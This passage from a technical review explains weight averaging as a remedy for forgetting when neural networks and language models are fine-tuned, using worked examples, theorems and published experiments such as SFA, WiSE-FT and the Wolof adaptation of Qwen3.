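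They also prove that some point on the line between the old and new weights has a total loss no higher than at either end. As stated, this is true of any two networks, because the end with the lower loss always qualifies. Some average is strictly better than both ends if the total loss falls as the line leaves the old weights and rises as it reaches the new ones. The proof assumes both slopes without establishing them. It assumes that moving straight from the old weights towards the new ones initially lowers the loss on the new task, which may not be true if training took a winding route, and that the loss on the old task is still rising at the new weights.

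Another assumption, that the old loss is at a minimum at θ_old, matters more for language models, whose developers usually stop training well before that point. The old loss then still has a slope at θ_old, which adds a term α∇L_old·Δ to the average's loss on the old task. This term shrinks only in proportion to α, so if it accounts for most of the forgetting, moving halfway back to θ_old removes about half of it instead of three quarters.

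### Giving each weight its own share

A single mixing share treats all weights alike, although an old ability may depend heavily on some weights and hardly at all on others. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and these losses:

L_old = x² + 0.1y²

L_new = 0.1(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

The old weights are (0, 0) and the new weights are (1, 1). Each has a loss of 0 on its own task and 1.1 on the other. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.275 on both tasks, a quarter of 1.1, as predicted.

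The old task's loss depends mainly on x and the new task's mainly on y, so it makes sense to keep x close to its old value and y close to its new one. Weighting each checkpoint's value by the curvature of its own task's loss does this. For x, the old and new curvatures are in the ratio 1 to 0.1, so the weighted mean is (1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1)/1.1, or about 0.09. For y it is about 0.91. At (0.09, 0.91) the loss is about 0.09 on both tasks, a third of the loss at the midpoint. This point is not on the line between the two checkpoints, so no choice of α could have produced it.

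Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, turned this idea into a practical method. For two checkpoints, each merged weight is

θ_j = [(1 − α)F_old,j θ_old,j + αF_new,j θ_new,j] / [(1 − α)F_old,j + αF_new,j]

F_j is the Fisher information of weight j, which measures how much the network's output probabilities change when that weight changes. It is estimated by squaring the slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weight, then averaging over training examples and the answers the network might give. At a well-fitted minimum, the Fisher information matches the curvature of the loss. Estimating it takes about as much computation as training on the same number of examples.

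The method also has a Bayesian interpretation. Many settings of a network's weights fit its data well, and one can picture them as a cloud around the trained checkpoint. A plain average of two checkpoints is the best compromise if both clouds are perfectly round. Fisher weighting allows for clouds that are narrow along the weights that matter and wide along the others.

Fisher information also connects averaging to KL divergence, which predicted forgetting well in some of the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the model's answers before and after is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is now the full Fisher matrix. This is quadratic in δ, and an equal average halves δ, so its KL divergence from the old model should be only about a quarter of the new model's. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) proves an exact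 link between KL divergence and forgetting for any kind of network. If a model has fully learned the old task, then on that task's data, the rise in its usual training loss equals the average KL divergence between its old and new answers.

Fisher weighting has brought modest gains. Matena and Raffel averaged an image model trained on ImageNet with versions of it fine-tuned on five other image collections. At the mixing share that gave the best accuracy on the other collections, Fisher weighting raised ImageNet accuracy by about 1% over a plain average.

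*Fishers for Free?* (2025) raises doubts about how much of the benefit comes from measuring the Fisher information correctly. It replaced the Fisher information with a running record of squared gradients that the training program had already collected, and this substitute did considerably better. But it could do worse when the fine-tuned models had not finished training.

### Weights that work together

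Matena and Raffel's formula uses one Fisher value per weight. The full Fisher matrix has one for every pair of weights, which for a model with a billion weights is 10¹⁸ values, too many to store. The two-weight regression model from the discussion of forgetting shows that leaving out the pairs loses information. In that model, task A requires the first weight to be 1, and then task B requires the two weights to add up to 2. Both losses are exactly quadratic.

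| Weights | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New: (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equal average: (1.25, 0.25) | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Average with the best α, 0.8: (1.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Weighted by curvature, weight by weight: (1.25, 0.5) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Weighted by the full curvature matrices: (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

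The equal average does what the quadratic argument promises and leaves a quarter of each error, yet its total is worse than that of the new weights. The new training did much more good on B than harm on A, so going halfway back gives up too much. A better α helps, and weighting each weight separately helps more. Only the full matrices reveal that task B does not care about either weight alone, just about their sum. With that information, the weighted mean

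(H_old + H_new)⁻¹(H_old θ_old + H_new θ_new)

lands exactly on the one setting that solves both tasks.

Störk shows that for quadratic losses in general, the best merge is a mean weighted by the tasks' full curvature, and a plain average is usually worse. He tested this on handwritten digits shown at five rotations, solving each rotation separately and then merging the solutions. He trained only the last layer of the network, which kept the curvature matrices small. The curvature-weighted merge reached 88.5% accuracy, close to the 90.3% achieved by the separate solutions. Its excess loss was 0.032, compared with 0.20 and 0.38 for two merges that did not use the tasks' curvature.

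No weighting can eliminate the error when two tasks need different values for the same weight. If the best value is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, and the two losses have equal curvature, the best compromise is 0.5. Each task then has a quarter of the error it would have at the other's best value. Störk calls this unavoidable error a distortion floor.

### Is the old loss really quadratic?

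The quadratic formula is exact in one common situation. If training changes only a final linear layer, the curvature of a squared-error loss is the same everywhere. Störk proves that forgetting then equals ½ΔᵀHΔ for a task the model had fully learned, so the α² rule is also exact. When the whole network can change, the rule is an approximation. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) states that the error grows with the cube of the distance the weights move, so the rule is reliable for small updates but not necessarily for large ones.

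Störk also gives a version that holds for any smooth loss, however far the weights move. In place of the curvature at the old weights, it uses an average of the curvature along the whole straight line from old to new, with more emphasis on the part near the old weights:

H̄ = 2∫₀¹ (1 − t) H(θ_old + tΔ) dt

This makes ½ΔᵀH̄Δ exact when the old slope is zero, but the α² rule can still fail. The average at α = 0.5 is halfway along the line from the old weights to the new ones, so its forgetting depends only on the curvature in the first half. If the curvature grows along the line, the average's forgetting is less than α² of the total. If the old loss rises steeply early and then levels off, the fraction is larger than α². An equal average might then keep most of the forgetting while losing part of the new skill.

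Experiments can show which of these happens in real networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) trained small image classifiers on rotated digits and on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes that they divided into separate tasks. After the first task, they trained one copy of the resulting network on the second task alone and another on both tasks together. The copy trained on both is the joint solution, the kind of model that sequential training would ideally produce.

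In the experiments, straight low-loss paths connected the joint solution to each of the two sequential solutions. Loss on the old task stayed low along the path from the old weights, and loss on the new task stayed low along the path from the new weights. The pattern continued through sequences of more than 20 tasks. Closeness to the first solution did not explain the low loss, since the sequential solution after five tasks forgot far more than the joint one despite being nearer to the first solution.

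The joint solution is not on the line between the old and new weights, so this result does not justify averaging them. The regression model has the same geometry. Its joint solution is (1, 1). The line from the old weights (1, 0) to that point keeps the first weight at 1, so the model still fits A perfectly all the way along it. The line from the new weights (1.5, 0.5) to the joint solution keeps the sum at 2, so the model still fits B perfectly. The direct line from the old to the new weights is the third side of the triangle, and every point between its ends gives errors on both tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the old loss also rose along the lines between sequential solutions in their networks, as it must, because each line ends at a model that has forgotten the old task.

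So averaging needs the old loss to rise slowly at first, without a hump in the middle that is higher than either end, because it cannot rely on the whole line having low loss. Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence on this from rotated digits, though they did not test averages. After a short training run on each task, the old loss had high curvature in the direction of the new weights, as the quadratic argument would suggest for a model that forgets. After a longer run, the curvature in that direction started low, but the model still forgot a great deal, so the curvature must have increased somewhere along the way. In this case, which favours averaging, an equal average should keep less than a quarter of the forgetting.

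*Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) measured the loss along the line between old and new weights in networks trained with replay, which mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training. On photographs from a subset of ImageNet, the loss on the old task rose steadily from the old weights to the new ones. In 100 runs, it was never higher between the two than at the ends, whether the model had learned two tasks or five. The new weights tended to stop near a steep edge of the region where the loss on the stored examples was low, and there the loss on other images of the old task was already higher. Averaging moves the model back from that edge. But these networks were an easier case than ones trained on new data alone, because replay had already kept the new weights close to a good solution for the old task.

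A moderate rise in loss may not reduce a language model's accuracy, because the model still gives the right answer as long as that answer stays more probable than the alternatives. Palit and colleagues traced the sudden forgetting of old facts largely to a single shift that pushes the model's responses to all of them towards the new answers. Averaging would shrink that shift along with the other changes from the new training. If halving the shift is enough to make the old answers the most probable again, the average could recover almost all of them, far more than the table of mixing shares suggests. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why averaging might work better when a model has lost access to knowledge than when the knowledge has been erased.

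### Theorems about averages in linear models

There are some guarantees for linear models. *Chunking* (Lee and Storkey, 2023) studies a learner that receives its data in chunks and cannot return to earlier ones. All chunks come from the same distribution, so the task stays the same, but networks still forget. After learning a chunk perfectly, the paper's image classifiers soon did no better on it than on images they had never seen.

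Ordinary linear regression with more examples than weights keeps nothing from earlier chunks, because each chunk has a single best solution and training finds it from any starting point. Bayesian linear regression avoids this by carrying forward both its current estimate and the curvature of the loss on all the data so far, and it gives the same answer however the data are divided. With a vague enough prior, that answer is the curvature-weighted mean of the separate chunk solutions. If the chunks are large and come from the same source, their curvatures are nearly identical, so a plain mean of the chunk solutions comes close to the Bayesian answer.

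Lee and Storkey's theorem makes this precise. With high probability,

‖θ_Bayes − θ_mean‖ ≤ (C/√S) × ε/(λ − ε)²

S is the number of examples in a chunk, λ is the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction, and C depends on the size of the inputs and targets. ε bounds the error in one chunk's estimate of the curvature. Apart from a safety margin, it is proportional to √(d/S) + d/S, where d is the number of weights. As the chunks grow, ε shrinks and the plain mean converges to the Bayesian solution.

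Neither of the theorem's main conditions fits the fine-tuning of a language model. Each chunk must have many more examples than the model has weights, but a language model has billions of weights and the fine-tuning set is often small. The plain mean also matches the weighted mean only when the two tasks have the same curvature, and a new task's curvature usually differs from the old one's.

The idea still worked for networks in Lee and Storkey's experiments. They trained image classifiers normally, kept a running mean of the weights from the end of each chunk, and used it only for testing. With the smallest chunks, this raised accuracy by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.2 on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 on Tiny ImageNet. Long after training on a chunk, the averaged networks also did better on its images than on unseen ones, which indicates that they had forgotten less.

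Averaging also usually helped when the chunks contained different classes of image. Across four methods that store old examples, the mean gain was between 6.4 and 12.0 points, although in two cases the averaged weights did worse than the final weights. Unweighted averaging combined with any of these methods also beat IMM, an older technique that uses Fisher-weighted averaging. But IMM had no stored examples, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of averaging is better.

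Evron and colleagues provide another guarantee, for their projection model of linear regression. Instead of the last weights, they considered the mean of the weights after each of k rounds, θ̄ = (θ_1 + … + θ_k)/k. Ignoring constants, their bounds on forgetting are:

| Order of tasks | Last weights | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle of T tasks | T²/√k | T²/k |
| Random | d/k | 1/k |

When tasks come in random order, a short proof limits the error of the averaged weights. Because the loss is quadratic, the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. Each of those errors is limited by how much the next projection is expected to reduce the squared distance between the weights and a setting that solves every task. These reductions cannot add up to more than the squared distance at the start, so their average over k rounds is at most a constant divided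 by k, regardless of the number of weights.

These are limits on the worst case, so a better limit does not mean a better model. For cycles, forgetting with the last weights also shrinks like T²/k in the worst known examples, so averaging may have no real advantage. It can also be clearly worse. In the two-weight model, the final weights' error on task A is about 0.001 after ten repetitions of A and B, but the average of the weights from the end of each repetition still has an error of 0.1 because it includes the bad early ones. For random orders, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) has since improved the best known size-independent bounds for the last weights, which further weakens the theoretical case for averaging.

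### What remains unproved for deep networks

Lee and Storkey describe a proof that averaging helps neural networks as an open problem. More recent theory fills in parts of the picture without solving it. Song and Zheng's survey includes a bound that covers deep networks: the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean of the losses at the two ends by at most

(M/8)‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

where M is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. This confirms that averaging is safe if the weights have barely moved. For larger updates it permits almost anything, because it assumes that the whole move was in the steepest direction. In the example with the losses x² + 0.1y² and 0.1(x − 1)² + (y − 1)², it allows the midpoint an old loss of 1.05, when the true figure is 0.275.

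The survey also reports a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that sufficiently wide two-layer networks, trained by ordinary gradient methods, are connected with high probability by straight lines along which loss stays low. Language models, however, have dozens of layers. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that width can be essential. In narrow networks, two optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) can provably lead to solutions with a barrier between them. In wide networks, the solutions belong to a single connected region, but a path between them within that region may have to bend, and averaging needs a straight path.

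Researchers mostly rely on language models' shared origin to infer that averaging them is safe. For example, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) appeals to linear mode connectivity to explain why blends of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model behave sensibly. But a shared start may not be enough if the new training has little in common with the old. When Mirzadeh and colleagues removed the structure that their tasks shared, such as consistent labels, they could no longer find a joint solution connected to the first task's weights by a straight low-loss path, even though training still started from those weights.

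No theorem yet predicts, before the new training begins, how a deep network's loss on the old task will rise between the old and new checkpoints. After training, a developer who still has test questions for the old abilities can measure this by averaging the two checkpoints in a few different proportions and testing each average on both tasks, which requires no further training.

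## How is the averaging done for a single update?

The simplest procedure is endpoint averaging, in which the model is trained on the new data as usual and its weights are then averaged once with those of the checkpoint from before the training. Wortsman and colleagues introduced it for image models as WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022). Ilharco and colleagues soon used the same average, which they called PAINT, to teach such models new tasks without reducing their performance on old ones. In *Model Merging* (2026), Crisostomi describes averaging with the base model as a common way to recover general skills after fine-tuning, but one studied less systematically than other kinds of merging.

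*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by fine-tuning ResNet-18, a small classifier trained on ImageNet, on other image collections. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.1% accuracy on the new images but cut ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 19.6%. Endpoint averaging brought ImageNet accuracy back to 54.2%, undoing about two thirds of the forgetting, but lowered accuracy on the new images to 80.2%. The paper's proposed method, which gives more weight to training examples that were already easy for the old model, did better than averaging on both ImageNet (65.2%) and the new images (83.9%).

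### Choosing the mixing share

Developers usually choose α by a sweep, which means testing several values on held-out questions and keeping the one they like best. The final score should come from a different set of questions, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck.

The "best" α has to be defined, because changing α improves one skill at the expense of the other. *Forget About It* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) considered only settings that scored at most one percentage point below ordinary training on the new task, and chose the one with the highest score on the old task.

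The whole procedure takes little compute. Averaging takes a couple of multiplications and an addition per weight, and nearly all the computing goes into testing the candidates. The averaged model is the same size as either checkpoint, so running it takes no more compute. The developer must, however, keep the old checkpoint.

### Wolof models that recovered, and one that broke

*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) describes how Orange Research used endpoint averaging to adapt Qwen3 models to Wolof, a language spoken mostly in Senegal. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights on 446,000 examples, most of them in Wolof. After a sweep over α, they chose α = 0.6, which combines 0.6 of the adapted model with 0.4 of the original. In the table, a score of 0 means random guessing and 1 is the best possible.

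| Model | Stage | Wolof understanding | Following instructions | Calling functions | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Original | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| | After Wolof training | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| | Averaged | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 8B | Original | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| | After Wolof training | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| | Averaged | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
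| 4B | Original | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| | After Wolof training | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| | Averaged | −3.49 | 0.14 | −0.45 | −1.53 |

In the two larger models, averaging restored much of the lost ability to follow instructions, and understanding of Wolof improved as well. The quadratic argument predicts that an average at α = 0.6 keeps 36% of the forgetting. For following instructions, the 14B and 8B models kept 38% and 39%. The match may be luck, because the argument is about loss and these are test scores. It certainly doesn't hold for function calling, where the 14B model kept 89% of its loss. (The adapted models had started calling functions when there was no need to.)

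The 4B average follows instructions worse than either of the checkpoints it combines, and its Wolof is far worse than random output. Lecorvé and colleagues suggest that the settings, which they had tuned only on the 8B model, may not suit other sizes. Size alone can't explain this, since the same averaging left the overall scores of the 1.7B and 0.6B models almost unchanged. A shared starting point did not guarantee a low-loss path here, and only testing revealed the problem.

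Orange made the released 14B and 8B models slightly differently. It followed the Wolof training with a round of DPO preference training, then averaged the weights of the original model, the Wolof model and the DPO model equally. This three-way average broke all the smaller models, so Orange released those without any averaging.

### Averaging during training

In endpoint averaging, the model never gets a chance to adjust to having been averaged. Kleiman and colleagues therefore average during training and let the model carry on learning from the result. Their method, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging (SFA), works like this:

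1. Save a copy of the weights before the new training starts. This is the reference checkpoint, θ_ref.
2. Train on the new data for a fixed share of the planned steps, such as a quarter.
3. Replace the current weights θ with (1 − α)θ_ref + αθ.
4. Continue training from there, and average again after each further quarter. The last average comes at the very end.

The reference stays the same throughout the update. The resulting model normally becomes the reference for the next update, though a developer can use an older checkpoint instead.

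SFA adds very little computation. In one set of runs with a 1.7B model, averaging took about 0.14% of the training time. The memory overhead was larger, as the copy of the weights occupied 6.9 GB and raised peak use from 83.3 to 89.7 GiB. SFA also needs a separate training run for each value of α, whereas endpoint averaging allows dozens of values to be tested after a single run.

### Averaging as a pull towards the old weights

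Each average is the answer to a small optimisation problem. If z stands for the weights just before averaging, the average is the x that minimises

½‖x − z‖² + ((1 − α)/(2α))‖x − θ_ref‖²

The first term penalises losing what the model has just learned, and the second penalises distance from the reference. At α = 0.5 they count equally.

If the averaging happens after every gradient step, it is the same as training with a penalty. Suppose a developer adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the loss on the new task. One gradient step is then

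θ_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)θ_t + ηλθ_ref − η∇L_new(θ_t)

With plain gradient descent, an ordinary step with the learning rate η/α, followed by an average with α = 1 − ηλ, gives exactly the same weights as a step with the penalty. The language-model experiments used a version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so for them the penalty is only an analogy. It is still useful because it shows that averaging limits how far the weights move without directly using information about which abilities matter.

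Averaging more often pulls harder unless α changes too. To spread one total pull over K averages, Kleiman and colleagues set

α_each = α_total^(1/K)

For a total of 0.5 over four averages, α_each is about 0.84, so the reference gets a share of about 0.16 each time. With no training in between, the four averages would halve the distance to the reference.

With training between the averages, the distance shrinks by less than half, because only the first quarter of the new learning is averaged all four times. A simplified calculation by Kleiman and colleagues assumes that each quarter of the training moves the weights by the same amount d in the same direction. The table applies the calculation to several procedures, including Lookahead, an optimisation method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 to make training more stable. Lookahead also averages at intervals, but each average then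 becomes the new reference.

| Procedure | α at each average | Final distance from the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | none | 4d |
| Endpoint averaging | 0.5 | 2d |
| SFA, four averages | 0.84 | 2.64d |
| SFA, four averages | 0.5 | 0.94d |
| Lookahead, four averages | 0.5 | 2d |
| Lookahead, four averages | 0.25 | d |

So the same α can restrain the model by very different amounts. At α = 0.5, SFA's fixed reference pulls the model back about twice as strongly as an endpoint average does.

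Results from real training are close to this calculation. When Kleiman and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8B-parameter language model, on law after mathematics, ordinary training moved the weights a distance of 91.0. Training with four equal averages moved them 24.2, which is 27% as far, compared with the 23% that the calculation gives.

### Mathematics, then law

The main experiments train a model on mathematics and then on three legal tasks, and measure how much of its mathematical ability remains. The older models lost nearly all of it. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about court rulings. Each figure comes from a single run. SFA used four averages at α = 0.5, and replay drew 10% of its examples from the mathematics data.

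| Procedure | Llama 2 7B: maths / law | Qwen2.5 1.5B: maths / law | Pythia 2.8B: maths / law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before law training | 42 / 21 | 60 / 26 | 38 / 19 |
| Ordinary training | 0 / 64 | 0 / 78 | 0 / 76 |
| Endpoint averaging, α = 0.5 | 0.2 / 61 | 1 / 81 | 5 / 74 |
| SFA | 46 / 53 | 35 / 79 | 31 / 67 |
| Replay | 49 / 46 | 51 / 79 | 33 / 72 |

Going halfway back to the old weights recovered almost none of the lost mathematics score, far less than the three quarters expected from the quadratic argument. The test may be part of the reason. The original Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models also scored 0 on it before any mathematics training, so it probably measures whether a model writes its answers in the trained style as well as whether it can solve the problems.

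Comparing SFA with an equal endpoint average is also uneven, because SFA pulls the weights about twice as strongly toward their old values at these settings. An endpoint average at α = 0.25 is a fairer comparison because it ends up about as far from the old weights as SFA does. With Pythia, it scored 27% in mathematics and 42% on CaseHOLD, against 31% and 67% for SFA. With Llama 2, it scored 10% and 55%, against 46% and 53%. At about the same distance, both models kept more of their mathematics with SFA, and Pythia also learned far more law. This is the best evidence that continuing to train after averaging has a benefit that a stronger endpoint average can't match.

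The advantage did not carry over to programming. When Llama 2 was trained on code and then mathematics, endpoint averaging scored 18% on code and 49% on mathematics, while SFA with two averages scored 17% and 44%. With four averages, SFA retained more coding ability (22%) but scored only 36% on mathematics. When Pythia was trained on mathematics and then code, the two methods gave similar trade-offs.

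Llama 2 probably didn't learn Terms of Service, a legal test that asks a model to classify clauses in online contracts, under either SFA or ordinary training. It scored 13% after SFA and 86% after ordinary training, but scores of 13% and 87% recur across different models in these experiments. The two add up to 100%, which suggests that about 87% of the clauses have the same label. A model with either score is probably giving the same answer every time.

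### The trade-off in a newer model

The Qwen3-1.7B experiments are more careful, with three runs per setting. The law score is now the mean of all three legal tests, and SFA's α is the total over four averages.

| Procedure | Mathematics (%) | Law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before law training | 74.8 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary training | 67.1 | 91.3 |
| Ordinary training, half the learning rate | 70.9 | 90.2 |
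| Endpoint averaging, α = 0.5 | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Moving average, used only for testing | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| Lookahead, α = 0.5 each time | 71.8 | 89.8 |
| SFA, α = 0.75 | 69.9 | 91.2 |
| SFA, α = 0.5 | 72.3 | 90.4 |
| SFA, α = 0.25 | 73.0 | 88.1 |
| SFA, α = 0.1 | 74.4 | 81.0 |
| SFA, α = 0.01 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| Replay, 1% of the text | 74.5 | 89.7 |
| Replay, 10% of the text | 75.8 | 88.8 |

Forgetting is much milder here, and any remedy helps much less. At α = 0.5, SFA and endpoint averaging kept the same amount of mathematics, but SFA learned about two points more law. Lowering α keeps more mathematics, at first with little loss in law and then with a large one.

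Kleiman and colleagues report that at α = 0.1 the model gained 45.8 points in law and lost only 0.4 points in mathematics. About half of the law gain comes from Terms of Service, where the score rose from 12.6% to 80.3%. If 87% of the clauses share one label, a model could score higher than 80.3% by always giving that label.

Replay looks better than averaging if the priority is keeping the mathematics. With 1% of old text mixed in, it beat SFA at α = 0.25 and α = 0.1 on both subjects. Because legal answers are short, though, the old examples made up about 11% of the words the model was learning to produce. The stored examples still took up less than a megabyte, compared with nearly seven gigabytes for a second copy of the model. The case for averaging is strongest when a developer doesn't have the old data or isn't allowed to keep them.

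### Longer streams and more elaborate rivals

Kleiman and colleagues also trained models on four text-classification tasks in turn: encyclopaedia entries by type, Amazon reviews by sentiment, Yahoo questions by topic, and news stories by topic. With Qwen3-1.7B and all weights trainable, the final average accuracy was 78.4% for SFA, 78.8% for replay and 79.8% for both together. So averaging can improve accuracy even when old examples are available.

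For larger models, they trained only LoRA's added weights and also compared SFA with AIMMerging, a more complicated method that combines replay with repeated averaging and monitors training to decide when and how strongly to average. They tested their own adaptation of AIMMerging, so the results may not reflect the published version. With Qwen3-14B, the final scores were 79.9% for SFA, 79.6% for Lookahead, 78.9% for AIMMerging and 78.6% for replay. In a timed comparison on one of the four tasks, SFA needed 18.5% less training time than replay and 36.3% less than AIMMerging.

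At smaller sizes SFA trailed AIMMerging, by 2.7 points at 1.7B and 0.4 at 8B. It led by 1.0 at 14B, and at 32B the methods were close again. These runs used fixed settings, which matter as much as the method, so they don't establish that averaging suits big models. When Kleiman and colleagues chose α on held-out data, Lookahead rose to 76.7% at 1.7B and 80.7% at 14B, compared with SFA's 74.0% and 79.9%. They chose α = 0.25 both times, a stronger pull than the standard setting.

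The order of the tasks also matters. When the second and third tasks were swapped, the 14B model reached 79.0% with no protection against forgetting and 79.9% with SFA.

### When to average, and towards what

The best schedule depends on how quickly the model learns. In the older language models, more frequent averaging at a fixed α preserved more mathematical ability, as expected from a stronger total pull. On sequences of 20 image-classification tasks, the best results came from averaging only near the end of each task, after 96% or 98% of the steps, and once more at the end. The image model took a large part of the training on each task to learn it, so earlier averaging probably interfered with learning.

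The choice of reference determines which abilities the pull protects. In one experiment with the 14B model, Kleiman and colleagues kept the checkpoint from just after the Amazon reviews as the reference for the rest of the sequence, instead of renewing it after each task. Final accuracy was 3.3 points higher on the reviews and 1.8 points lower on the Yahoo questions, a later task. The 3.3-point difference varied a lot between runs, and the two versions also used different values of α. But comparisons at equal α, on held-out data from one run, showed differences in the same directions.

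### Would a lower learning rate do as well?

A lower learning rate also keeps the weights closer to where they started, and it requires no averaging. In the four-task stream with all weights trainable, SFA beat ordinary training by 10.3 points when both used the same learning rate. When each method used its own best learning rate, the lead shrank to 1.1 points, and SFA was ahead in only two of three runs. SFA still lost less on earlier tasks, 2.8 points compared with 4.7 for ordinary training.

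The law experiment gives a similar result. Halving the learning rate cut the drop in Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics score from 7.7 points to 3.9, and SFA cut it further to 2.5. In two more comparisons, with settings Kleiman and colleagues had fixed in advance, ordinary training at the lower rate did slightly better than SFA in both subjects. Over all five runs, SFA led by 0.65 points in mathematics and 0.11 in law, both smaller than the variation between runs.

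These comparisons start from a model that was already worse at mathematics than the original, because the mathematics training had lowered Qwen3-1.7B's GSM8K score from 79.9% to about 75%. Ordinary training on law directly from the released model caused far more forgetting, lowering the mathematics score to 28.2%. Asking the model for a worked solution did not restore the ability. Endpoint averaging, Lookahead and SFA all prevented most of this loss. Of the three, SFA learned the most law, scoring 89.9% compared with 91.1% for ordinary training. Averaging can help most in this kind of update, but the experiment did not include ordinary training at a lower learning rate, so it is unclear how much forgetting that simpler change would have prevented.

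## What happens when averaging is repeated over many updates?

Developers usually update a model more than once. For each update, they have to choose which weights to start training from, which to release, and how to combine the saved checkpoints. The choice of starting weights affects the average most, because it determines whether old updates fade from the average or stay in it.

### How much of each update survives

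Suppose a developer always trains on from the latest unaveraged weights and keeps a moving average beside the training. After update t, the moving average is

m_t = (1 − α)m_{t−1} + αθ_t

Here θ_t is the newest trained checkpoint and m_0 is the original model. Writing out the earlier averages shows that a checkpoint from k updates ago makes up α(1 − α)^k of the current average. After ten updates, the original model's share is (1 − α)^10, which is 35% for α = 0.1 and 0.1% for α = 0.5.

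These figures are shares of checkpoints, and each checkpoint here also contains every earlier update, so the average retains more of the early training than the figures suggest. An update made k updates ago is part of the k + 1 newest checkpoints, whose shares add up to 1 − (1 − α)^(k+1). At α = 0.5, the average contains 50% of the newest update, 75% of the one before it, and 99.9% of one made nine updates earlier, so it lags behind the latest weights. This lag protects old abilities only for a while, because nothing restrains the training itself. If the unaveraged weights lose an ability for good, the average loses it a few updates later.

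The alternative is to start each update from the last average. If Δ_t is the change that update t makes before averaging, the result after T updates is

θ_avg = θ_original + α(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T)

Averaging only makes each update smaller. In the formula for the current weights, the original weights still appear in full, and every update is multiplied by the same α, however old it is.

| Start each update from | Release | Share of an update made k updates ago |
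|---|---|---|
| Latest unaveraged weights | The same weights after training | 1 |
| Latest unaveraged weights | Moving average | 1 − (1 − α)^(k+1) |
| Moving average | Moving average | α |
| Original model | Moving average | α(1 − α)^k |
| Original model | Equal average of all T checkpoints | 1/T |

Old updates shrink only in the last two rows. In those rows, training starts from the original model each time, so each checkpoint contains only its own update.

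A constant share doesn't guarantee that an old ability survives, since later updates can still undo it. Suppose a weight starts at 0, α = 0.5, and each update starts from the previous average. If one update trains the weight to 1 and no other update changes it, averaging brings it to 0.5, where it stays. If every update trains it to 1, averaging brings it to 0.5, then 0.75, and to 0.999 after ten updates. In that case, the old value disappears as fast as the original checkpoint's share does in a moving average.

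Most updates presumably fall between these cases. If they move the weights in unrelated directions, the distance from the original model grows with the square root of the number of updates. At α = 0.5, four such updates move the weights as far from the original as one unaveraged update would, and by the quadratic argument they do about as much damage to the original abilities. Repeated averaging slows forgetting but doesn't limit the total, so a longer series of updates needs a smaller α.

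Developers also average checkpoints within a single pretraining run, mainly to smooth out noise from the latest steps. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a language model trained on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It reports that while the learning rate was steady, averages of recent checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than the checkpoints themselves, and the final base model was such an average. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried similar averages and found none uniformly better than the checkpoint its developers had already chosen. Neither result provides much evidence about forgetting, because the training data did not switch from one task to another.

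### Six dialects and five languages

In *Weight Averaging*, an early test of starting from the average, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022) trained a small speech recognition model on six dialects of English in turn and, in a second experiment, on five languages. They compared α = 0.5 with α = 1/t, where t is the number of tasks so far, which gives the sixth dialect a share of one sixth. The table gives the percentage of words the final model got wrong, averaged over all tasks, and how much that percentage rose on average for earlier tasks after the model first learned them.

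| Procedure | Dialects: errors / rise | Languages: errors / rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.3 / 2.5 | 34.7 / 22.2 |
| Replay of 2,000 stored recordings | 14.2 / 1.3 | 23.7 / 8.1 |
| Averaging, α = 0.5 | 13.9 / 0.8 | 21.8 / 4.8 |
| Averaging, α = 1/t | 13.7 / 0.1 | 20.3 / 1.2 |
| A separate model for each task | 13.1 / 0 | 17.0 / 0 |

Averaging beat replay in both experiments. The experiment with languages was the harder test, although each language had its own output layers and shared only 71.5% of the weights with the others.

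Vander Eeckt and Van hamme were surprised that performance on the old dialects held up so well at α = 0.5, because the first model's share of the average was below 2% by the end. The result makes sense because training on each new dialect started from the averaged model, so the final weights were the first model's weights plus half of each of the five later updates.

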